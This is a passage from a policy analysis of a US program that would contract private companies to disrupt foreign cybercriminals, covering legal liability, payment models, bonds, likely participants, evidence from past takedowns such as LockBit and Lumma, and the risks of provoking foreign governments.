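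The SAFETY Act of 2002 would help much less. It limits the liability of companies whose approved security products or services are in use when an act of terrorism occurs. It would not normally cover damage a company caused while hacking fraudsters.

Congress could pass a new law to protect companies from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), which discusses how lawmakers might respond to *Hencely*, cites a statute that makes the government the defendant in place of contractors sued over atomic weapons tests. If Congress copied that statute unchanged for the hacking program, the Portuguese retailer would lose its American claim against the company and still be unable to sue the government, because the harm occurred abroad. It would then have more reason to sue in Portugal.

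Congress could avoid this by also creating a way to compensate foreign victims. It already allows the attorney general to pay claims for harm arising from the Drug Enforcement Administration's operations abroad. A similar arrangement for the program would give victims a reason to settle.

None of these measures would prevent a foreign prosecution. The US government could pay for lawyers and refuse extradition requests, but only the other country can promise not to bring charges. The safest approach would be to get that country's consent before an operation, though a hostile government would probably refuse.

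| Remedy | What it could cover | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capped indemnity in the contract | Judgments, settlements and legal costs, including abroad | Only the amount set aside |
| Public Law 85-804 | Very large claims and uninsured losses | Must help national defense; Justice Department not authorized |
| SAFETY Act | Claims in American courts after an act of terrorism | Unlikely to apply to most of the program |
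| New legislation | Lawsuits in American courts; payments to foreign victims | Does not bind foreign courts |
| Consent of the foreign government | Prosecution in that country | Hard to get where the program would be most useful |

Jake Williams, another adviser quoted by IANS, thinks a future administration might end the program, and a lawsuit could arrive years after the operation that caused it. Any indemnity clause would therefore need to state that it continues after the program ends.

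### Whether large companies will accept the risk

Bailey doubts that large companies will take part on the present terms. In October, Bailey (2026) argued in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives of companies able to work at scale are unlikely to accept operations with ill-defined legal and operational risks. At the August webinar, he had said that companies were "buying a lot of risk without much protection". His argument is strongest for multinationals, whose foreign staff, assets and customers face risks that Washington cannot fully control.

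The administration does not seem to have answered him publicly. Supporters outside government mostly argue that the program is needed. In September, *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) discussed Lawfare writer Tom Uren's argument that the memorandum is "unexpectedly measured" and that companies could pursue gangs the FBI has no time for. Hardy accepts that the need is real but thinks such arguments understate how little the memorandum offers companies. He is right that the government's need for help does not make the work safer for a company.

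Some large companies were pressing for clearer rules before Trump signed the memorandum. In early June the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which is affiliated with the law firm Venable, launched the Cyber Operations Policy Coalition. Its members include Microsoft, the telecoms company Lumen and the anti-ransomware firm Halcyon, and Bailey is one of its advisers. The center's *From Consensus to Action* sets out the coalition's aims, which include clear legal frameworks, better-defined authorities and a shared understanding of acceptable conduct. It does not specifically ask for immunity or indemnification.

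Letting companies act without asking permission at each step could increase their legal risk. At the launch, Tonya Ugoretz, a former senior FBI official now at the consulting firm PwC, said that companies could not keep "asking permission every time a certain step is going to be taken", according to Washington Technology's *New coalition will enter legal debate over industry’s role* (2026). The contractor defense covers only what the government ordered or authorized, so a company that made more of its own decisions would be liable for more of the consequences unless Congress or its contract protected it.

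## How would companies be paid, and which would join?

Companies do not yet know what they would earn. The memorandum requires each company to sign a contract with the Justice Department or DHS but contains no terms on pay, and DiMolfetta reported that the administration had still not settled how companies would be paid in mid-October. The memorandum applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the two departments can spend only money that Congress has provided for such work. Hardy finds "no apparent financial incentive" in the memorandum and doubts that the program will attract enough talent to make a meaningful difference.

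### Why companies cannot simply volunteer

Some large companies already disrupt criminals at their own expense. Microsoft and Google use their threat intelligence in civil lawsuits, technical countermeasures and partnerships with the government, according to Bloomberg Government. They have a commercial reason, because the criminals attack their products and customers. Cooper and Chertoff think the program's arrangements might resemble these joint efforts.

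But the Antideficiency Act, which also limits the government's power to indemnify contractors, generally forbids federal officials to accept voluntary services. The rule prevents agencies from accepting work they have no budget for and then leaving Congress to deal with the claims for payment. It has an exception for emergencies that threaten life or property. Officials may also accept free work if the provider agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for payment.

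A participating company could sign such a waiver. That might suit a software company if a gang is robbing its customers, but not a small firm that earns its income from hacking. Cooper and Chertoff expect the departments to address pay when they invite companies to bid.

### What each way of paying would reward

Suppose a company can pursue either of two gangs. The first runs investment scams and keeps $10 million in cryptocurrency wallets that the company can reach. Disrupting it would take a month and cost $200,000. The second locks hospitals' computers, launders its ransoms quickly and has only $100,000 on hand. Disrupting it would take six months and cost $1.2 million. In this invented example, the company's choice could depend heavily on how it is paid.

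| Payment method | Profit from the scam gang | Profit from the hospital gang |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 for each completed operation | $300,000 | Loss of $700,000 |
| Costs, plus a fee of 8% of estimated costs | $16,000 | $96,000 |
| A quarter of the money seized | $2.3 million | Loss of $1.175 million |

A flat payment for each operation would encourage companies to choose quick jobs. A company could also earn more by splitting one campaign into several small operations. If it were paid only after finishing an operation, it would have a reason to continue when it should stop.

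The departments could instead negotiate a fixed price for each job. The company would keep whatever it did not spend, which would encourage it to be efficient but also to skimp on work that officials cannot easily see, such as checking who else uses a server. Fixed prices work best when the company can predict its costs, as it might when building a tool. The cost of an intrusion is harder to predict, partly because the company does not control how long officials take to approve it.

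Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee. Federal law forbids a fee set as a percentage of actual spending, so the parties often fix it in advance. The company could afford to pursue the hospital gang, and it would lose little by stopping if something went wrong. But it would have less reason to finish quickly. It would also need an accounting system that satisfies government auditors, which large contractors have and start-ups often lack.

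Somebody also has to pay for the work of preparing proposals. Finding a gang's servers and drafting a plan could take weeks, and the directors may turn the plan down. If the government paid only for approved operations, companies would tend to propose easy, familiar targets. Paying separately for research would reduce this tendency.

### Letters of marque and a share of the loot

The letter of marque is the oldest method in the example and the most profitable. It was a government license for a private ship to capture an enemy's merchant vessels. The owner paid for the ship, crew and guns. If a court ruled a capture lawful, the owner and crew shared the proceeds from selling the captured ship and its cargo. Aspen Digital explains that this appealed to the early United States because it had little naval power and little money to build more.

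Commentators soon compared the program to privateering. Jeff Gray, who leads incident response training with CISA, wrote that the United States had "just revived privateering for the digital age", according to Defense One. But Gray acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, since Congress, not the president, grants letters of marque.

The program also does not promise companies any of the money they find. In CyberScoop's *A bold new strategy or a dangerous precedent?*, Robert Graham, chief executive of Errata Security, notes that the memorandum does not cover what happens to seized assets.

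Under Mike Lee's bill to revive letters of marque, hackers would be "splitting the profits with the federal government", as Hardy quotes Lee. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* similarly proposes that "cyber corsairs" help law enforcement seize fraudsters' assets in exchange for a share of them. Where extradition was unlikely, the corsairs would seize as much money as possible in support of the Treasury's sanctions office. The article argues that this would cost far less than the current system.

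Paying companies a share of the money they seize would cost the government less, but victims might bear some of the expense. An enemy merchant's cargo usually belonged to the enemy, but much of the money in a scammer's wallet belongs to the people the gang defrauded. In the example, the company would keep $2.5 million that could otherwise go back to the victims. They might still accept this, since three-quarters of their money is better than none. Ari Redbord, head of policy at the cryptocurrency-tracing firm TRM Labs, asked in CyberScoop whether the program could include a victim compensation fund. Such a fund would come out of the same money as the companies' share.

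Paying companies a share of seizures would also give them no reason to pursue the hospital gang. It might even encourage them to wait for a gang's wallet to fill before proposing to seize it.

A limited version may be possible without a new law. The attorney general can already pay awards for information or assistance that leads to a forfeiture, normally up to $500,000 or a quarter of the proceeds, whichever is less. In the scam gang example, the company could receive $500,000 and make a profit of $300,000. The government would usually need a court order to take ownership of the money, which would provide a check similar to the old prize courts. CSIS recommends starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, and officials could use it to test these awards.

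Privateering fell out of favor in the 1800s because of the violence it unleashed and the mercenaries it encouraged, security consultant Davi Ottenheimer told CyberScoop. Many privateers, including Captain Kidd, turned to piracy after losing their commissions, according to Defense One. A company that earns a fee for its time is less tempted to go after money for its own sake.

### Fees from victims and public agencies

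Participating companies could also earn money from the commercial agreements through which businesses and public agencies pass on threat information. The White House text does not specify who pays whom. A company might pay a bank for its data, or charge the bank a retainer to track the gangs attacking it and propose operations against them. A hospital chain could make the second gang in the example worth pursuing by paying the company $1.3 million.

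This would bring in money without an appropriation, but companies would have a reason to put their paying clients first. A large bank can afford a retainer, while a rural school district or a pensioner who has lost savings to a romance scam probably cannot. The directors could reject proposals that served only a client's interests, but they could not approve proposals that nobody had paid a company to write. State governments could pay on behalf of small towns. Cooper and Chertoff connect the provision on public agencies to recent cyberattacks on municipal water and waste treatment facilities, which Iranian proxies probably carried out.

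A fee for an operation would be harder to justify than a fee for research. Every operation is carried out on the federal government's behalf, and agencies generally may not supplement their appropriations with outside money unless Congress allows it. If a bank paid a company to carry out an operation that the Justice Department had ordered, the bank would come close to funding the department. The arrangement would also resemble a victim hiring a firm to hack back. The operating procedures could address both concerns by allowing retainers but banning payments that depend on an attack. Companies must disclose these agreements to the NCC, so officials should be able to find out who is paying for what.

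### Where federal money could come from

The program probably cannot use most of the $1 billion that Congress set aside for offensive cyber operations in the July 2025 tax and spending law. CyberScoop reported that the money is for US Indo-Pacific Command, which covers Asia and the Pacific. According to PYMNTS's *Defense Department to Spend $1 Billion on ‘Offensive Cyber Operations’*, the law does not specify which operations or tools would qualify.

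This gives the Defense Department wide discretion, but it doesn't make the money available to Justice or DHS. Agencies may spend an appropriation only on its intended purpose and generally need statutory authority to transfer it to another department. The Defense Department might be able to pay Justice for work that served the command's mission, such as an operation against scam compounds in Southeast Asia. It would be much harder to argue that disrupting a ransomware gang in Eastern Europe served that mission.

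Justice and DHS would therefore have to rely mainly on their own budgets. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.3 billion for cybersecurity at Justice, up $312 million, and $3.0 billion at DHS, down about $222 million, according to GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget*. The DHS figure includes CISA's work defending networks. The Office of Management and Budget separately lists $12.5 billion for FBI salaries and expenses.

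These totals do not show how much the program could spend. The administration probably wrote the requests before Trump signed the memorandum, so they are unlikely to include money specifically for the program. The departments could still pay companies from existing accounts for investigations if the work fit those accounts' purpose.

Fiscal 2027 began in October under a stopgap funding law, and such laws usually bar agencies from starting new activities. The departments could argue that disrupting cybercriminals is not a new activity and that they are only hiring help.

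DHS might be a less dependable customer than Justice. A dispute in Congress over immigration enforcement shut the department down from 14 February to 30 April 2026, a record, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. During a shutdown, an agency generally cannot sign new contracts and may be unable to pay its contractors on time. A company with little cash might therefore prefer a contract with Justice.

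### Entry standards

One standard that companies must meet is "proven performance of cyber operations". This favors firms that have worked for the NSA, the CIA or Cyber Command, because few others have had a legal way to take part in hacking foreign targets. Many security companies break into systems with the owner's permission to test defenses, and the operating procedures could count that experience. They could also count the staff's earlier government work. Otherwise, a start-up founded by former NSA hackers might fail to meet the standard despite having better people than an established contractor.

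The security requirements could have a similar effect. Companies will probably need clearances for their staff and premises, because some of the program's rules are classified. A company can apply for a facility clearance only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it.

CSIS welcomes the requirement to admit small specialist firms as well as large ones, because the current system for supplying offensive tools has long excluded start-ups and boutique firms, which has reduced the US advantage over China. It urges the departments to make it easier for small firms to join and to guide them through the contracting rules. Sponsoring their security clearances would be a practical way to help.

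### The million-dollar bond

The memorandum also allows Justice and DHS to require a company to maintain a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it does not comply with its contract. For escrow, the company sets aside its own cash, while for a bond it usually pays a yearly premium to a surety, a type of insurer. If the company defaults, the surety pays the government and then seeks the money from the company, so a forfeiture could cost the company the full amount either way.

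The following figures are only illustrative. They are based on a small firm with annual revenue of $5 million and a large one with $5 billion, both making a 10% profit, and a bond that costs 2% a year.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual profit | $500,000 | $500 million |
| Yearly bond premium of $20,000 | 4% of profit | 0.004% of profit |
| $1 million held in escrow | 20% of revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
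| Forfeiture of $1 million | Two years' profit | About 18 hours' profit |

The small firm could probably afford the premium, though a surety might ask it for collateral. Forfeiting the bond is the greater danger. If the firm expected to make $100,000 from an operation, a 10% chance of forfeiture would wipe out the expected profit. The loss would matter little to a large firm, so the departments would have to demand a bond well above the minimum to influence its behavior.

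Hardy criticizes the memorandum for leaving "non-compliance" undefined. The term could cover both a late report and a wrecked hospital database. Crowell & Moring warns that automated tools could trigger a forfeiture by exceeding the approved limits. The uncertainty could also discourage companies from reporting mistakes, because a company that admits hitting the wrong server may give the government grounds to take its money. The procedures could reduce this problem by reserving forfeiture for recklessness and concealment.

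American privateers posted bonds too. An 1812 law required $5,000 for most ships and $10,000 for those with more than 150 men, and the bond also covered damage a privateer caused by violating its instructions. The memorandum sets a single minimum for companies of every size and reserves none of the forfeited money for people a company has harmed.

### Who is interested

Cooper and Chertoff expect the participants to be mainly traditional defense and intelligence contractors, along with newer, small firms that specialize in offensive hacking. Many of these companies already have staff with security clearances and experience selling to the government. Bloomberg Government reported in February that defense contractors already had multimillion-dollar contracts to help with offensive cyber missions. Steptoe thinks the program could create a new industry that attracts both established technology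 companies and start-ups.

Interest was growing before Trump signed the memorandum. In April, Rob Joyce, the former NSA official, told Defense One that people in Silicon Valley with no government ties were discussing how they could help with offensive work. Joyce is a partner at DataTribe, which invests in young cybersecurity companies, so he has a stake in this market. Insurance Journal reported that the firm's co-founder, Michael Janke, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that many defensive firms could easily use their skills to launch attacks, but the work would be financially and legally risky and might put off customers and investors.

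Joshua Steinman, a former Trump White House cybersecurity official who now runs the security firm Gavalnick, told CyberScoop he expected a lot of interest in the program. He sees criminal groups as "low-hanging fruit" that companies can pursue while government staff keep the most sensitive work.

Large security companies have sounded less enthusiastic. Adam Marrè, Arctic Wolf's chief information security officer, told Defense One in April that security leaders agreed the private sector did not want to be deployed for offensive hacking. Ryan Anschutz, who leads incident response at IBM's X-Force, thought that prevention would achieve more and that some federal agencies were far better at offense than private companies. But Kevin Spease of the contractor ISSE Services said companies have "far better expertise". Even if Anschutz is right, the government might want companies for extra capacity.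 Google has set up a unit to disrupt hackers, but its executives deny that the unit is offensive.

In February, Drew Bagley of CrowdStrike told Bloomberg Government that "unfettered hacking back" would have many unintended consequences. Bruce Byrd, the general counsel of Palo Alto Networks, expected companies to have more room to disrupt hackers but did not want them "taking a sledgehammer to every intrusion".

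These executives all spoke before the memorandum, and Bagley objected to companies acting without the kind of control the program requires, so their remarks do not show that their companies would refuse to join. But the program does not remove the commercial risks. The day after the memorandum's release, Michael Garcia, a former senior CISA official, told CyberScoop that he was unsure whether enough companies would take part. He wondered whether foreign governments would cut ties with those that did.

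The choice of targets could also affect who joins. CSIS reports that companies have been pushing to do more against low-risk criminals, and that many large victims are eager to retaliate. But companies fear that cartels would take revenge on their staff. CSIS suggests that some might sign up for patriotic reasons and then reconsider if the government asked them to pursue cartels. It wants the Justice Department and the FBI to have plans for protecting employees from physical attacks as well as cyberattacks.

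Cooper and Chertoff think that technology, defense, cybersecurity and infrastructure companies that hackers often target may choose to supply information rather than take part in operations. Specialist contractors could therefore end up carrying out most of the operations, using information from much larger companies.

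## Would the program reduce cybercrime?

Past operations have weakened criminal groups for a few months, and in one case for more than a year, but there is little sign that they have reduced the overall number of attacks. The program could lead to more of these operations. How many more depends on whether the government mainly lacks people to carry them out, or mainly lacks intelligence, approvals and help from other countries.

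### What the $20.8 billion counts

American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet. The figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which adds up the losses in about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The total was 26% higher than in 2024. Reported losses have risen almost 400% since 2020, according to CyberScoop.

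The fact sheet's description is not quite right, because the total includes businesses' losses as well as consumers', and almost $1.6 billion of it comes from complaints filed in other countries. The total also includes losses to domestic criminals, whom the program does not target.

Fraud accounts for about 85% of the losses. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost victims $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. Businesses lost another $3 billion to emails that tricked them into paying the wrong account.

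Ransomware makes up only $32 million of the total, but this figure is far too low. It usually leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs. It also omits losses from victims who report no amount or who go directly to an FBI field office. Broader estimates are much higher but less certain. *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) cites one that puts American losses from cyberattacks at $320 billion in 2023, along with a World Bank survey that stresses how hard such data are to judge.

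Most evidence about disruption concerns ransomware and other malware, but most reported losses come from fraud. An approach that works against malware may not work against fraud.

### The case for the program

Many cybercriminals live in countries that rarely arrest them, so governments have increasingly tried to disrupt their operations instead. Uren (2026) argues in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea* that the US government has too few people for this. The FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the NSA concentrates on foreign intelligence and Cyber Command on warfare. As a result, hundreds of groups steal from Americans without interference.

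Uren considers the program a measured response because it targets only criminals and puts officials in control. But he thinks only agencies that help respond to scams or cybercrime should be able to nominate targets.

A recent European case supports his point about capacity. In early November 2026, a German-led group of police forces acted against an investment fraud network after a four-year investigation (Muncaster, 2026, *Police Seize 100+ Servers After Four-Year Investment Fraud Probe*). They arrested seven people and seized more than 100 servers, but the known losses were only a little over €4 million (Markovic, 2026, *Police seize over 100 servers linked to investment fraud*). Police cannot spend four years on every gang of that size, but they caught suspects, which a company hacking from the United States cannot do.

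Companies might also act faster than the government. In October 2025 Dartmouth College brought together thirty experts from government, industry, universities and investment firms to discuss offensive hacking. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, reports that criminals often make mistakes, such as leaving a server badly configured, that give hackers a brief chance to get in. Security companies tend to notice these mistakes first because they can see attacks on their customers. In September 2025, for example, the security firm Huntress published research on an attacker who had downloaded a free trial of its software. Participants thought the government was too slow to hear about such chances, authorize action and act.

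DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus recommend a pilot program against foreign cryptocurrency scammers and ransomware gangs, which they consider fairly low-risk targets.

Supporters do not necessarily expect to destroy the gangs. Stephen Boyer, the founder of the security firm Bitsight, doubts that it is possible to eliminate them fully, but thinks that degrading some of them would help people around the world, according to IT Brew's *Should the private sector be able to hack foreign cybercriminals?*

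### What happened after earlier takedowns

TrickBot was a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into organizations' networks. In September and October 2020 Cyber Command reportedly sent the infected computers a false configuration file that cut them off from the criminals' servers. Microsoft and several partners then used a court order to get hosting companies to shut those servers down. By 18 October Microsoft had counted 128 servers, including dozens the criminals had added in response, and reported that 120 were offline.

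Ten days later, federal agencies warned hospitals of an imminent wave of ransomware attacks by criminals using TrickBot. The botnet remained active through 2021, and its operators abandoned it for newer malware in early 2022. Police were still targeting TrickBot in May 2025, according to Spamhaus' *Operation Endgame*. The 2020 operations took down almost all the known servers but left the people who ran them free to rebuild.

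The operation against LockBit in February 2024 had much better results. LockBit rented its ransomware to affiliates, other criminals who broke into networks and negotiated the ransoms. Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other police forces took over the group's systems, including the leak site where LockBit named victims and published data stolen from those who refused to pay. They also arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, according to Police Professional's *NCA leads global operation to disrupt ‘world’s most harmful cybercrime group’*. In May, the United States, Britain and Australia named and sanctioned LockBit's leader, Dmitry Khoroshev.

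By then LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen 73%, and its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. LockBit opened a new leak site but padded it with old victims and other gangs' attacks. The agency was assessing its own work after less than three months, but the drop is large, and the agency counted attacks as well as servers.

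The police damaged LockBit's reputation as well as its equipment. They learned who the affiliates were and showed that the gang routinely kept stolen data after victims had paid to have it deleted. Up to 114 affiliates had paid to join and never earned anything. One assessment in Computer Weekly attributes the operation's success largely to combining several methods at once.

Even so, LockBit came back. Researchers found at least a dozen victims in September 2025, 19 months after the takedown, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers*. Half of the attacks used an older version whose tools had leaked in 2022, so other criminals may have carried out some of them. But in the first quarter of 2026, LockBit was one of four groups that together claimed 41% of all victims, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware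 Q1 2026*. The incident response firm Arete argues that the sanctions on Khoroshev may still reduce LockBit's income, because they should make victims reluctant to pay.

Lumma Stealer recovered much faster. It was an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and other data from infected computers. In May 2025 the Justice Department, working with Europol and Japan's cybercrime center, used a warrant to seize websites that criminals relied on to distribute it. Microsoft filed a civil suit at the same time to take down or block 2,300 domains. The security firm Trend Micro found that by July the number of accounts Lumma targeted had returned to its usual level.

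American courts have limited power abroad, and DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus point out that this method is also slow. Getting the Lumma court order probably took four or five days, while some hackers change domains daily. The program would be faster only if officials approved operations more quickly than judges grant orders.

### Repeated strikes on shared tools

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have increasingly targeted malware that many gangs share, in a campaign called Operation Endgame. In May 2025 they disabled about 300 servers and 650 domains and obtained 20 arrest warrants, according to Hive Security, a blog that relays figures from Le Monde and European officials. In November 2025 they disrupted more than 1,000 servers.

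The campaign continued in June 2026 with action against 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*. The main targets were the infostealers StealC and Amadey, and SocGholish, which infected visitors to hacked websites. Microsoft cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 victims' computers, according to The Hacker News' *Amadey and StealC Malware* (2026).

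Five months later, on 12 November, police forces from nine countries announced that they had dismantled another 102 StealC servers, according to Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Either the June operation had missed many servers or the criminals had replaced them. The November operation also targeted CastleRAT, which gives criminals remote control of computers, and Gootloader, which the Justice Department blames for about $28.8 million in losses since 2018. It is too early to know how long either will remain disrupted.

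Cybercriminals have recovered from police takedowns before. Police took down the Dridex botnet in 2015, but its operators revived it, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*. One of them had administered Gameover Zeus, a botnet that police took down in 2014.

Police usually report how many servers they seized, which does not show whether crime fell. But seizures can help victims even if the gang soon returns. After the June operation, investigators found more than 24 million stolen logins from 384,000 computers, according to the Dutch police notice *Operation Endgame*. People can check whether their logins are included and change their passwords before anyone uses the stolen ones.

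### Why ransom payments fell

If disruption works, criminals should earn less. Two sets of figures suggest that ransomware gangs did earn less in 2024. One comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency and estimates payments from the transactions it can identify. The other comes from FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crime unit, which counts the payments that banks and other financial firms report.

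| Year | Chainalysis | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion (early estimate) | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | No comparable figure |

The 2023 Chainalysis figure is from ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, and the later ones are from Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). Chainalysis expects its 2025 estimate to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments, and that increase could erase the apparent decline from 2024.

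FinCEN's data show that ransomware payments fell by a third in 2024, after the LockBit takedown, while the number of incidents fell only 2%. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) suggests that British and American action against two gangs may have caused the drop. But payments also dipped in 2022 and then reached a new high in 2023, so a fall over a year or two may not last.

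Payments could also have fallen for reasons other than policing. Chainalysis credits better incident response and closer attention from regulators, as well as law enforcement. Companies with good backups can restore their files without paying. In 2025 the number of victims that gangs claimed rose 50%, while the share who paid fell to about 28%, possibly a record low. This suggests that more victims were able to refuse, or no longer trusted the gangs. The LockBit operation may have added to that distrust, but these figures don't measure how much.

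The figures are also unreliable in other ways. Gangs sometimes list old victims or other gangs' victims on their leak sites. Chainalysis found that the median ransom rose from about $12,700 in 2024 to $59,600 in 2025, but the median in a survey by the security firm Sophos (2026) fell from $1 million to $769,000. The two datasets probably cover very different kinds of victim.

Criminals also move between gangs. According to Check Point Research, affiliates commonly join surviving gangs after a police operation. Its *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* counted 1,592 new victims on more than 85 leak sites that quarter, 25% more victims than a year earlier, even though several prominent gangs had shut down.

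Prices for access to hacked networks do not suggest a shortage either. The average fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the firm Darkweb IQ that Chainalysis cites. Takedowns that made access scarce should have raised the price. But Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation, AI tools and a glut of stolen passwords, so the price might have fallen further without the takedowns.

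Disruption probably helped reduce payments in 2024, but the evidence that it reduced the number of attacks is much weaker. Chainalysis similarly concludes that operations have raised criminals' costs without drastically reducing attacks.

### What the critics doubt

A security company may notice a small gang that the NSA is not looking for, and officials can compare the company's findings with their own intelligence before approving anything. The program therefore does not need companies to be better than the NSA at working out who is behind an attack. Jason Kikta of Automox, who called the memorandum "all flash, no bang" at the Institute for Security and Technology webinar in August, thought it "farcical" to suppose that they are. He is probably right about skilled hackers who hide their identity.

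Kikta also expected the contracts to be expensive. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology replied that this might be acceptable if the money bought speed and the government supervised the work closely. He could see the logic of spending billions of dollars on contractors to get results within a year, but he was not sure he would agree with it and had not seen the administration propose such a budget. Without that much money, the program might carry out too few operations to affect crime overall. Leiserson also doubted that the program could be both fast and careful not to spoil investigations, and that doubt applies even if the program has plenty of money.

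CSIS worries about the overlap between criminals and governments. Some Chinese state hackers commit crimes on the side, and North Korea's hackers steal to evade sanctions. CSIS says experts also think the scam compounds in Southeast Asia have ties to the ruling elites of Cambodia and Thailand, or at least their tacit approval. So the groups behind the largest reported losses could be among the hardest to classify as either criminals or state actors.

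Uren doubts that governments would complain if a company hacked criminals in their countries. But a hacked gang with powerful friends may find it easy to replace its premises and equipment, so even an operation that causes no diplomatic trouble could have little lasting effect.

### Is the government short of hackers?

Even if disruption works, hiring companies will help only if a shortage of hackers limits it. The takedowns suggest that this shortage is one of several limits.

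The best argument for more hackers is that operations have to be repeated. If a typical gang recovers in two months, as Lumma did, keeping 100 gangs down would take 600 operations a year. The FBI carried out 50 of its sequenced operations between the start of 2025 and September 2026, or about 30 a year. Companies could provide much of the extra labor.

But the two executive directors would then have to approve more than two operations every working day, each after checks with other agencies. If officials could review only 100 proposals a year, companies could carry out at most 100, however many hackers they employed. Approving long campaigns against a gang, instead of single strikes, would ease this problem but give companies more discretion.

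Companies could address two of the Dartmouth participants' three complaints about the government by helping it hear about opportunities sooner and act on them faster. The third complaint is about authorization, which companies cannot speed up and the program's reviews could slow further.

Limited intelligence about criminal networks has also held back investigators. Otto reports that they had difficulty identifying CastleRAT because of its methods for avoiding detection. Gootloader's operators eluded police for a long time by repeatedly changing their complex methods, until international cooperation made it possible to take the network down, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). Participating companies could find and watch such networks, so they would add some intelligence as well as labor.

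The companies' extra labor would matter most in countries that refuse to cooperate, and less where foreign police are willing to help. Security firms including ESET, Proofpoint and IBM's X-Force supported the June operation without the program. Local police can also arrest people. The FBI's work with Indian authorities led to about 175 arrests at fraudulent call centers and similar operations in 2025.

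### Fraud may need a different approach

Disabling servers may do little against investment scams, because a scammer can set up another fake trading website and keep talking to the same victims through a messaging app. Warning the victims, which doesn't require disrupting the scammers, may work better. In 2025 an FBI project called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency scams, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each, though it can only guess how much they would otherwise have lost.

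The FBI also works with banks to stop stolen money before criminals can move it. In 2025 it helped freeze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it took up.

Both efforts depend on learning quickly who the victims are and where their money is going. A participating company that broke into a scam compound's systems might find lists of victims and payment accounts. Using that access for surveillance could prevent more losses than attacking the servers, if the company passed what it found to the FBI at once. Disrupting the services that launder the proceeds might also help, because many gangs can depend on a single service. *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FBI, Europol and others seized the domain of AudiA6, which laundered ransomware payments, and arrested suspects.

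### Measuring success

CSIS wants the White House, preferably through the national cyber director's office, to set measures for evaluating the program. These are mainly meant to help judge how well the program is governed and whether the Justice Department and DHS should still oversee it after a year. Uren also wants to know what the program achieves and whether that justifies the cost.

Measuring success by the number of operations or seized servers would reward companies for attacking equipment that criminals can cheaply replace. Other measures would be more useful, but each has weaknesses.

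| Measure | Sign of success | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time until a gang returns to its former level | Recovery takes longer | The gang may return under another name |
| Number of active affiliates | They quit without joining rivals | Hard to count without access to the gang's records |
| Reported losses from the kinds of fraud targeted | They fall compared with other fraud | Victims may report more or fewer crimes |
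| Total ransom payments | They stay lower for several years | Early estimates often rise later |
| Price of access to hacked networks | It rises | AI and other changes also affect it |
| Money frozen or returned to victims | It exceeds the program's cost | Favors gangs with full wallets |
| Wrong targets and spoiled investigations | Few or none | Companies may not notice or report them |

A lasting drop in payments to brokers who sell access to hacked networks could be an early sign that ransom payments will fall. Chainalysis found that ransom payments tend to rise within about 30 days of a surge in payments to these brokers.

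Officials could also test the program's effect more directly by listing 20 similar gangs, choosing ten at random to disrupt first, and comparing the two groups over the next six months. AI-assisted attacks and better backups would affect both groups, so a difference between them would more likely be due to the operations. But affiliates might move from the disrupted gangs to the others, which would make the program look more effective than it was, so officials would also have to check whether total attacks by all the gangs had fallen.

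## Could the operations provoke foreign governments or set a precedent?

More operations against criminals would create more chances to anger a foreign government. A company might hit hackers who secretly work for that government, or break into a computer on its territory. Governments have rarely retaliated on a large scale for cyber operations, so a serious crisis over any single one is unlikely. But the United States would be responsible under international law for what the companies do, and other countries could copy the program for purposes Americans would dislike.

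### Criminals with official friends

Some of the best-documented ties between criminals and a state are in Russia. In 2017 the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and protecting criminal hackers involved in the breach of Yahoo. One of the hackers also broke into other systems for personal profit. The Treasury says Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the cybercrime group Evil Corp, worked on projects for the FSB while the group stole money. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* describes both cases.

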